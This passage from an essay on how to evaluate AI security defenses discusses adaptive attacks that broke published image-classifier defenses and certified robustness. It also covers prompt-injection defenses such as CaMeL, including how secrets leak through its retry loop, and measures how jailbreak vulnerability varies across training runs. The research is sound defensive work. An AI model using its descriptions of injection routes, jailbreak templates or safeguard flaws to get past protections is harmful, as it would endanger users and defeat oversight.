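A single failure is still some evidence against the weaker claim. Suppose that, before testing, the defense seemed equally likely to help 90% of models or only 30%. It would fail on a randomly chosen model 10% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, so one failure makes the 30% figure seven times as likely as the 90% figure.

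In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defenses that leading machine-learning conferences had recently accepted. They cut the accuracy of every one substantially below what its inventors had reported. Almost all the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one.

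One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradients become useless to an attacker. But Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only the network's output scores sometimes work when gradient-based attacks don't.

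These refutations are hard to dispute. The team had the inventors' source code and kept to the threat models the inventors had chosen. They contacted all the inventors, and everyone who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked. The inventors had presumably demonstrated each defense on a network that suited it, so a failure there counts more against the defense than a failure on a random network. For most of the thirteen defenses, the attacks reduced the defended network's accuracy to that of a baseline model, so Δ was about zero.

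Even so, Tramèr and colleagues did not conclude that the underlying techniques "hold no merit whatsoever". They thought other versions might improve robustness, but that any such claim would need support from a strong adaptive evaluation. The failure of all thirteen defenses is also not an estimate of how often defenses fail in general, because the team picked each one to illustrate a different idea.

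Later work has justified this caution in at least one case. One of the thirteen defenses was a generative classifier, which learns what images of each class look like and picks the class under which a new image is most likely. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) built a different generative classifier from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. Their classifier adds noise to the image, has the model predict that noise once for each class, and picks the class whose prediction has the smallest error. Under adaptive attacks it classified 75.67% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, 4.77 percentage points more than the best adversarially trained network.

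The same paper also attacked a rival defense, DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Using exact gradients cut DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 71.29% to 44.53%. Diffusion models therefore did well in one defense and much worse in another, and neither result shows whether they are useful for defense in general.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a newer, less successful defense that resembles ME-Net, another of the thirteen. In both, the changes an attacker makes to an image look meaningful to a person, which had seemed a sign of real robustness. The newer defense also did well against a leading automated attack, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that it was much less robust than its inventors had claimed. Repeated failures like these, unlike a single failure, are a reason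 to doubt the idea the defenses share.

### Showing that a level of robustness is reachable

A single network can show that a certain level of robustness is achievable, and this is most informative when nobody has reached that level before. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, while four other defenses with the same limit on pixel changes fell to between 0% and 9%. One network at 47% was enough to show that the problem wasn't hopeless, and a second would have added much less.

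Evidence that a defense works is less final than evidence that it fails, because a stronger attack may still break it. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, in any of five fields of misuse. This shows that a commercial system can withstand that particular search. It doesn't show which of the developers' many safeguards was responsible, so another company would not know which ones to copy to get the same result.

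The claim also has to cover how much the defense reduces the system's usefulness. Anthropic's first prototype of Constitutional Classifiers showed that a system could resist universal jailbreaks, but it refused far too much ordinary traffic to show that a system could do so and remain useful. Showing that requires a single system with both properties, so evidence of robustness from one system can't be combined with evidence of usefulness from another.

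One success is very weak evidence of how often a method works. If a method succeeds on the only model anyone has tried, a 95% confidence bound rules out only success rates below 5%. Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. A team that trains 20 networks with a method that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success, and it may publish only that one.

The released version of the language model BERT was not typical of its own training recipe. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes an attempt to reproduce it. With the original one million training steps, the new models matched BERT on a question-answering test but did worse on a broader set of language tasks. With two million steps, they matched it on the broader set but did much better on question answering, so neither setting reproduced both scores. The released BERT showed what a network could achieve, but it was a poor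 guide to what other runs would produce. These tests measured ordinary performance, but a single network's robustness could also be atypical of its recipe.

### Randomized smoothing

A proof of robustness holds for untested attacks, and if it makes no assumptions about the network, it holds for untested networks too. The standard example is randomized smoothing. Other researchers proposed the method first, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection it guarantees.

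The method starts with any image classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an image, the method makes many copies of it and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. This voting procedure is a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the base classifier.

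Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. An attacker who moves the image by a distance less than R cannot change the answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

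Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.64 would let an attacker change 100 pixel values by about 16 steps each on the usual 255-step scale, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. With two classes, the classifier that suffers most is one whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the direction of movement. After the move, it gives the original label with probability

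Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers this probability from 90% to about 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote is tied. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. The radius is also the largest that anyone could prove from p_A and p_B alone, because for any longer move there is some base classifier that would change its answer.

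Cohen and colleagues write that the theorem "assumes nothing about *f*", the base classifier, so it applies even to architectures that nobody has invented yet. But the radius R depends on how consistently the base classifier labels noisy images. If another network's probabilities on the same image are 0.6 and 0.4, its radius is only about 0.13. An ordinary network may do badly because it has never seen such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The theorem also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a large radius if the network gives it consistently.

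Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and left at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius the evaluator can certify with σ = 0.5 is about 1.9.

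More noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but makes images harder to recognize. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labeled 67% of images correctly without an attack, and it was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49%. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 lowered accuracy without an attack to 57%, but the classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 1.0 for 37% of images. With 100,000 samples, σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius that large. With σ = 1, accuracy without an attack was 44%, and 12% of images were correct and certified at a radius of 3.0.

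The experiment tested whether the theorem's guarantee was useful in practice. A guarantee with a radius close to zero on every real network would be true but useless, and one well-trained network was enough to rule this out. At the time, smoothing was the only method with a working guarantee for full-size ImageNet images. The 49% figure applies only to one base architecture with one training procedure.

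Changing the base classifier can raise certified accuracy without changing the theorem. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) adapted their generative classifier to noisy images and combined it with smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 70.7% of images, 6.1 percentage points above the previous best. This gave generative classifiers, one form of which had failed in 2020, a guarantee that no future attack can break within that radius.

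In live use, the system takes fewer samples and declines to answer when the vote is too close, so an attacker may be able to make it decline often, even with changes smaller than R. The guarantee covers only changes measured by this kind of distance, so a rotated image, for example, could fall well outside it.

### Rules outside the model

Developers have no standard way to define a small distance between two emails, but they can limit what a language-model agent can do after reading one. Training a model to ignore injected instructions, or a classifier to detect them, reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls such defenses heuristic and contrasts them with systems that track where data came from and enforce fixed rules about its use.

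CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known system of this kind. It uses two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never reads untrusted data such as incoming emails. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, such as a date or an account number, but can't call tools. The software that runs the program labels each value by its source and checks those labels before sensitive actions, such as sending money.

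If an email contained hidden instructions, only the quarantined model would read them. Even if that model were completely fooled, it could not add a step to the program to forward the user's messages. This part of the protection comes from the design, so it doesn't depend on how well either model resists persuasion.

However, the rules protect only as far as the software enforces them correctly, and CaMeL has no proof that it does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways for secrets to leak. First, CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a secret condition causes the program to change it. If the condition causes the program to skip the change, the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. Second, CaMeL doesn't track the loop that reruns failed programs, so an attacker could learn one bit from whether each attempt was blocked,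 and eventually recover the whole secret. Both flaws are in the software, so a better language model wouldn't remove them.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps. Roughly, this means secret data can't affect what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. The result holds for every program in the language, whichever model writes it. The developer still has to label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

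They then built an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on 16 simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They used nine attacks on each task and ran every combination three times. They also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off, though not all of the attacked runs finished.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
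|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The number of tasks an agent completes depends partly on the model, which has to write a working program. But with only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points either way, so the difference between Randori's 36 and 31 could be due to chance. CaMeL's checks reduced the number of completed tasks by a similar amount on both models, probably because its rules make many of the tasks impossible for any model.

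The attack results show that security can also depend on the model in a less obvious way. Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as a file containing a bill to pay. Randori therefore lets the model declare certain data trustworthy when it writes the program, before it has seen the data. Both successful attacks replaced the contents of such a file with a fraudulent payment request. For programs without such declarations, the guarantee holds even if the attacker fully controls the model. When a model can make exceptions, security depends partly on how often and how sensibly it does so, and an evaluator has to measure that separately for each model.

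The benchmark alone would have been weak evidence for the checks, because very few attacks succeeded even with CaMeL's checks off. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so separating the two models was usually enough to stop it. The main reason to trust the checks against new attacks is Randori's theorem, which CaMeL lacks.

### When only one model is available

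Many single-model studies report only that a defense worked fairly well on one model, rather than refuting a rule, reaching a new level of robustness or illustrating a theorem. Often the researchers tested one model because they had no other. A university can't train a second copy of a frontier model to see whether a result repeats, and some defenses need access to internal activations that only the developer has.

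There is a good case for publishing such results anyway. If millions of people use the model, its robustness matters whether or not the result generalizes. Publishing also lets other researchers repeat the test on their own models. A rule that every study must cover many frontier models would leave the subject to the few organizations that can afford it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), a study of model use in published language-technology research, documents unequal access to models across institutions and countries. It cautions against treating a study as weak merely because it omits the newest commercial model. A similar caution could apply to studies that omit a second or third model.

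One objection is that readers will generalize from one model anyway, and authors often encourage them to. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI as a category rather than the models tested, and that the odds of this rise by about 23% a year. In their hypothetical example, a study of GPT-4o mini with no tools is reported as "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" in the abstract and "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" in the news. Readers could just as easily conclude that a defense that worked on one model works on language models in general.

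Authors can answer this objection by wording the claim to fit the evidence. Tests on one model can support the claim "This safety prompt lowered the attack success rate of Mistral-7B from 40% to 10% on these 400 attacks," but not the method claim "Safety prompts protect language models." *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, recommends similarly narrow wording: "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output Y."

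*Emergence World* (2026) is a good example from a field where experiments are expensive to repeat. Its experiments placed ten AI agents in a simulated world for 15 days, with a different model in each of several worlds, but ran each condition only once. The paper therefore presents its observations as illustrations and makes no statistical claims about which model is better.

Careful wording has a small effect on how broadly readers think a finding applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine. Some conclusions were general statements in the present tense, like "statins reduce the risk", and others were in the past tense. The past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower on a five-point scale of how broadly the finding applied, and slightly higher for credibility.

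Non-experts interpreted the general statements more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and the chatbots' interpretations were broader still. Chatbots can also remove an author's careful wording. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tested ten models and found that they tended to extend conclusions beyond what the original texts claimed, and that newer models did worse than older ones. Authors should therefore name the model in the title and abstract, where it is most likely to be carried into a summary.

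The objection is thus a better reason to reword results than to withhold them. But narrow wording can also show how little a result matters. If few people use the model and the result shows only ordinary robustness and involves no theorem, the main reason to care about it is that the defense might work on other models. Researchers often use a small model as a stand-in for a large one, and the result then matters only to the extent that it carries over to models they haven't tested.

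## How much robustness differs between training runs

Anyone who relies on a method claim will apply the defense to a network from another training run, so it matters how much results vary between runs. In the most direct study on language models, repeating pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as changing the data did. That study measured how vulnerable the models were, not how much a defense helped them, and a defense's benefit could vary less between runs than vulnerability does.

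### Where the differences come from

Two runs with different seeds start from different weights and go through the examples in a different order. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it, so the two networks' weights diverge.

Giving both runs the same seed removes these two differences but doesn't make the runs identical. Training chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. Because the chip rounds each result, a different order gives a slightly different total. Chang and colleagues started three runs of a one-billion-parameter language model from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After one step, nearly all the groups of weights differed between runs by a few parts per million. After 100 steps, the difference had grown to about 2%. The team also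 repeated a full pretraining run with the same seed. The distance between the final weights of the repeat and the original was 94% of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed.

After pretraining, the developer post-trains the resulting "base model" by fine-tuning it on example conversations, including refusals, and often on pairs of better and worse answers. The order of these examples is also random. Hardware seems to matter much less at this stage, probably because post-training is shorter and both copies start from a fully trained network. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time with the same seeds. The prompts each new copy refused matched those the old copy refused as closely as a single model's refusals match when it is given the same prompts twice.

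### Equal accuracy, different behavior under stress

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why such differences can go unnoticed. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. A developer who checks only test accuracy can't tell these models apart, so arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one the developer deploys.

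This differs from a more familiar problem, in which every model learns the same bad habit from the training data. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so relying on them would have helped any network classify those images. A flaw like this in the data should make identically trained networks fail in the same way, but D'Amour and colleagues found that they often fail differently. They trained several models that differed only in arbitrary choices and gave them stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe behavior that ordinary test data don't cover. If all the scores fall equally, the data are the likely cause, but if the scores vary between models, the training procedure is underspecified. They found such variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language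 processing and prediction from health records.

Searching for adversarial examples is an especially demanding stress test. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All ten were about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. For each of 100 test images, a verification program then tried to prove that no change below a certain size could alter the network's answer. At one size limit, it succeeded on an average of 54% of images, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks.

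Le and Cao chose limits at which the proofs were starting to fail, where small differences between networks have the largest effect on the score. At a slightly smaller limit, where the average score was 82%, the standard deviation was still 22 points. The program also had only five minutes per image, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack would succeed.

Their second task, detecting frost in photographs of Mars, gave standard deviations of 5 to 12 points. With 100 images, chance alone could produce a spread of up to about 5 points, so chance may account for much of the variation on this task. Splitting the images into two halves supports this. The networks that did best on one half of the digit images nearly always did best on the other half, but on the Mars images the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31.

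Le and Cao note that 11 papers on certified robustness reported gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong, because the ten networks trained on digits had no defense, and networks trained for robustness may vary much less. The result is a good reason to repeat training runs, but it doesn't show that the published gains were noise.

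### Which jailbreaks work

Chang and colleagues started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs, using three models for each of 25 data recipes. They made two finished models from each base model, changing only the order of the examples in the safety training. Each of the 150 finished models then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge labeled each response as a refusal or not. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its responses that weren't refusals, leaving out incoherent ones.

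To compare two models, the team correlated their vulnerabilities across all the prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the team corrected for this noise:

corrected correlation = r / √(R₁R₂)

Here r is the measured correlation, and R₁ and R₂ are the models' reliabilities, meaning how closely each model's results agree between two halves of its responses. For the best-studied recipe, two models built on the same base model had an average r of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, so the formula gives 0.984.

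| What two models share, besides the safety training | Corrected correlation | Success of one model's most effective prompts on the other, relative to the first | Chance that a prompt that nearly always works on one does so on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

The correlation fell by 0.173 when the models no longer shared a pretraining run, and by only another 0.032 when they no longer shared a recipe either. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

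Much of the 0.811 correlation arises because all the models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues could remove this shared pattern on 1,212 of the prompts, because each combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates, the standard texts that attackers wrap around a request. After they subtracted the average effect of each template and request, the gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

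The common part may matter more to an attacker. The third column of the table covers the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model. These prompts were about 7% less successful on another run of the same recipe. An attacker who prepares prompts on one model would therefore lose little by using them on another run.

The same 7% can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a team collects prompts that succeed 80% of the time on an undefended model, then tries them on a defended model from a new pretraining run. The prompts would succeed only about 74% of the time even if the defense did nothing.

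Rankings of attacks carry over less well. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared only the recipe. A developer who guarded against only the most effective template would therefore usually have chosen the wrong one for the next run. Each template was scored on only 5 to 24 prompts, so templates with similar scores can easily switch ranks, which probably explains many of the changes between models that shared a pretraining run. But when one template led another by 10 to 20 points, the order reversed in 25% of comparisons between runs of the same recipe and in only 2% between models that shared a run. Noise from the small number of prompts would affect both figures.

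A model's weaknesses show which pretraining run it came from. For each of the 75 pretraining runs, the team took one post-trained model and looked for the model with the most similar weaknesses among 75 that were post-trained with another seed. The closest match came from the right pretraining run every time, and with just 50 random prompts it still did 98% of the time. Identifying the recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder, with 24 correct answers out of 50.

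These results don't seem to depend on one model size or one set of refusals. The gap was slightly larger at 150 and 300 million parameters, and it hardly changed when the team used a different public collection of safety data. The judge could have created part of the gap by making the same mistake on near-identical responses, so two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The gap in uncorrected correlations was 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The judge therefore probably didn't create the whole gap, though it may have inflated it.

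### Repeating a run from its own seed

To test whether reusing a seed reproduces a model's weaknesses, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed. After safety training, models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe and far below the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run.

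Other runs copied only the starting weights or only the data order of an existing run. Pairs that shared one of these correlated at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. So neither has a detectable effect of its own on which jailbreaks work, at least in these few runs. Tiny rounding differences are apparently enough to give a run different weaknesses.

Publishing the code, data and seed therefore doesn't let other researchers recreate a model's particular weaknesses; they need the weights. An evaluator also can't treat two runs as one model just because they used the same seed.

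### How often a model breaks

Two models can have almost the same ranking of prompts from easiest to hardest and still differ in how often they comply. Chang and colleagues saw this while checking their post-training on OLMo 2 1B, an open model, by running the final stage with three seeds. The three versions refused 53%, 48% and 47% of the prompts in one jailbreak collection, yet the correlations between the versions were at least 0.98. Repeating the post-training with unchanged seeds gave 53% again.

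Across the 150 models, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average vulnerability (95% interval 12% to 70%), the base model within its recipe for 32% (16% to 59%), and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). These intervals are too wide to show whether the recipe or the pretraining run matters more. But the recipe fairly clearly matters more for how often a model breaks than for which prompts break it.

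The differences are modest in percentage points. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a single model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points. Because these spreads are nearly the same size, a researcher who compared two recipes using one model of each would often choose the wrong one. In this study, 23% of such comparisons contradicted the ranking based on all six models per recipe.

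Using three base models, each post-trained once, cuts the typical error from 3.4 points to 2.0. Post-training one base model many times helps less. The variance shares imply that about 2.7 of the 3.4 points come from the pretraining run, and repeating post-training on the same base model would not average that out.

A developer mainly needs to know whether a new product has a new base model. If it does, the old red-teaming results are a poor guide to its particular weaknesses, even if the data and safety training are unchanged. If the developer has only post-trained the old base model again, the known jailbreaks will probably still be the ones to worry about, but the overall rate needs measuring again. The second conclusion is less certain in practice, because developers usually change the post-training data between versions, whereas Chang and colleagues mostly changed only its order.

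The study has other limits. All the main models came from one family of pretraining runs and one post-training procedure, and the largest had a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models. Repeating the study at a larger scale would take a lot of compute, since a single run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours in another project. The judge also counted too many responses as compliance. Its average vulnerability estimate was 53%, which fell to 28% after a check against human labels.

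More importantly for claims about a defense method, all 150 models had been through safety training, and the study didn't measure the same models without it. It therefore shows how much vulnerability varies, but not how much the defense's effect, Δ, varies.

### The noise floor

A noise floor is the spread of results researchers get when they repeat an experiment without changing anything they mean to study. If one version of a method beats another by less than that spread, a single comparison can't show that the change in the method caused the improvement.

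Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give an example from outside security. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek, and spent several weeks building new training datasets because accuracy wouldn't improve. They then trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. They describe this variation as roughly twice the usual margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions, which was ±3.4 points. Every effect they had been trying to explain was smaller than 7.7 points, and they withdrew five conclusions.

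Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance between training runs. The 95% interval for the standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two runs scored nearly the same and the third did much worse, partly because it stopped recognizing true statements in logic questions. The variation may therefore come from an occasional failure rather than from small differences among all runs. If a defense fails this way in one run out of three, an evaluation with only two runs could easily miss it.

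The noise floor also differs between quantities. The same three models all reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers in the wrong format ranged from 3% to 41%. Researchers therefore can't estimate the noise floor for a defense's effect from a study of accuracy, or even of attack success rates. They have to repeat the comparison with and without the defense.

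Effects too small to detect with a single run can be measured with enough runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 seeds per version to detect a 6.3-point effect reliably, and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect.

### Whether the effect of a defense is steadier

Because Δ is the difference between two attack success rates, its steadiness depends on how closely they move together from run to run. If both rates have the same standard deviation s across runs, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

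standard deviation of Δ = s√(2(1 − ρ))

Among runs of one recipe in the jailbreak study, s was 3.4 points. With that value, the standard deviation of Δ is 1.5 points if the correlation is 0.9. If the correlation is 0.5, it is 3.4 points, the same as for the level. If the correlation is zero, it is 4.8 points, so Δ varies more than the level.

The correlation should be high when the defense is a filter or a safety prompt, because both rates come from the same network. It should be about zero when researchers train the defended and undefended networks separately from scratch, because chance differences in one run don't affect the other. If a very strong defense brings every model's rate close to zero, Δ varies about as much as the undefended rate does, even though the defended models are all about equally safe.

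The best evidence that robustness varies little between training runs comes from adversarially trained image classifiers. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) repeated ordinary adversarial training and an improved version five times each on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack averaged 52.6% and 54.9% respectively, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.13 points. The 2.3-point gain is about ten times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, so one run of each would almost certainly have shown that the improved version was better.

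Robustness was similarly steady across other repeated runs. The standard deviation was 0.06 to 0.07 points over three runs in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) and 0.15 points over five runs in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025). It was larger, about 0.3 to 0.8 points, for the two methods in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021).

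The noise can still matter when two methods have similar results. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), two versions of a faster training method reached 63.0% and 62.1%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6 over three runs. These results aren't enough to tell which version is better.

Randomness in the attack adds very little to these figures. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended image classifiers, repeated its standard attack on four fixed networks with four seeds and got nearly the same accuracy for each network every time.

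These papers report the accuracy of defended networks, not Δ, but here the two vary by about the same amount, because a strong attack of this kind reduces the accuracy of nearly every undefended network to almost zero, leaving it little room to vary. The average benefit of adversarial training for image classifiers therefore appears very steady from seed to seed, as long as the architecture, the data and the attack stay the same. However, researchers mostly publish such checks for their own methods, and they might never have published an unstable one.

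There is less evidence for language models, and it mostly concerns the last stage of training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a defense that disturbs a model's internal activations during fine-tuning to provoke harmful answers, and trains the model to refuse anyway. They applied it to the chat version of Llama 3 8B with three seeds and compared it with ordinary refusal training. The figures after ± are standard errors across seeds.

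| Attack | No added defense | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% ± 1.6 | 6.8% ± 2.1 |
| A search adds a string of tokens that makes the model comply | 19.7% | 3.9% ± 1.2 | 0.9% ± 0.2 |
| Another language model keeps rewording the request | 8.9% | 14.3% ± 1.0 | 3.3% ± 1.0 |

For the first attack, Δ for the stronger defense is 42 points. A standard error of 2.1 over three runs implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between runs, so any single run would have shown a large benefit. In the third row, refusal training seems to have made the rewording attack more successful, which shows that a harmful effect can be repeatable too. But all three seeds started from the same base model, so the experiment doesn't measure differences between pretraining runs, which were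 the largest source of variation between models trained with the same recipe in the jailbreak study.

In two other studies, large effects were also distinguishable from seed noise. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured text-injection attacks on fine-tuned versions of the model Laya. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time on one version and 29.5% on a copy trained with another seed, but only 2.7% on a version whose training data included examples of injections. Using the second undefended copy instead of the first would change Δ by less than two points. The defended version was trained with only one seed, so its variation between seeds is unknown. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful answers increased after fine-tuning with all five seeds, even where the size of the increase varied by nine points.

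Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, come closest to varying the pretraining run. They adversarially trained text classifiers built from two families of language models, in sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, each size from its own pretraining run. On several tasks, five rounds of training lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Before this training, robustness had differed greatly between sizes. On one task, an attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest model but less than 20% of the time on the largest. The models were therefore much closer in robustness after training than before it, so Δ in percentage points must have varied widely. Because size and pretraining run changed together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

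None of these studies tested language models with and without a defense across several pretraining runs of one recipe. Researchers could do this by post-training the 75 base models from the jailbreak study again, with ordinary conversations in place of the safety data. Comparing the results with the published safety-trained models would show how the effect of safety training varies between pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues needed about 32 GPU-hours per model for post-training and testing, so all 75 would take about 2,400 GPU-hours, slightly more than three new pretraining runs.

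## Whether a defense that works on one model works on others

Defenses that help one language model often help others, but the benefit varies widely, and a few defenses protect some models while making others easier to attack. How much a defense helps a new model may depend on whether the developer adjusts it to that model or copies it unchanged.

### Retuning a defense and copying it

A developer can bring a defense to a new model either by repeating the whole procedure on that model or by copying a finished defense that was tuned on another. Adversarial training takes the first approach, because each network trains on attacks found against itself. Copying a safety prompt, a refusal example or a string of protective tokens takes almost no work, but the copy is not adjusted to the new model.

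Testing a defense by copying it unchanged to a new model gives little evidence about whether it would work if retuned for that model, and vice versa. If a copied prompt fails on a new model, a prompt tuned for that model might still work. And if a method has worked on ten models when tuned separately for each, an operator who copies one of the ten tuned versions to an eleventh model has no assurance that it will help.

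Some defenses depend on the protected model more than others. As *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out, a defense that has the model check requests itself relies on that model's judgment, while a separate filter that reads only the prompt gives the same result whichever model it protects.

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) gives an early example of copying a defense from one model to others. The defense is a meaningless-looking string of 20 tokens that the system adds after the user's prompt. A search program builds the string by repeatedly finding the jailbreak that works best against the current version, then swapping tokens to make a refusal more likely. The team ran this search on Llama-2-7B and used the resulting string unchanged on other models. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests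 before and after adding the string.

| Model | Another language model keeps rewording the request | Handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (used for tuning) | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Vicuna | 82% → 16% | 79% → 70% |
| Qwen | 68% → 4% | 58% → 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 0% → 0% |

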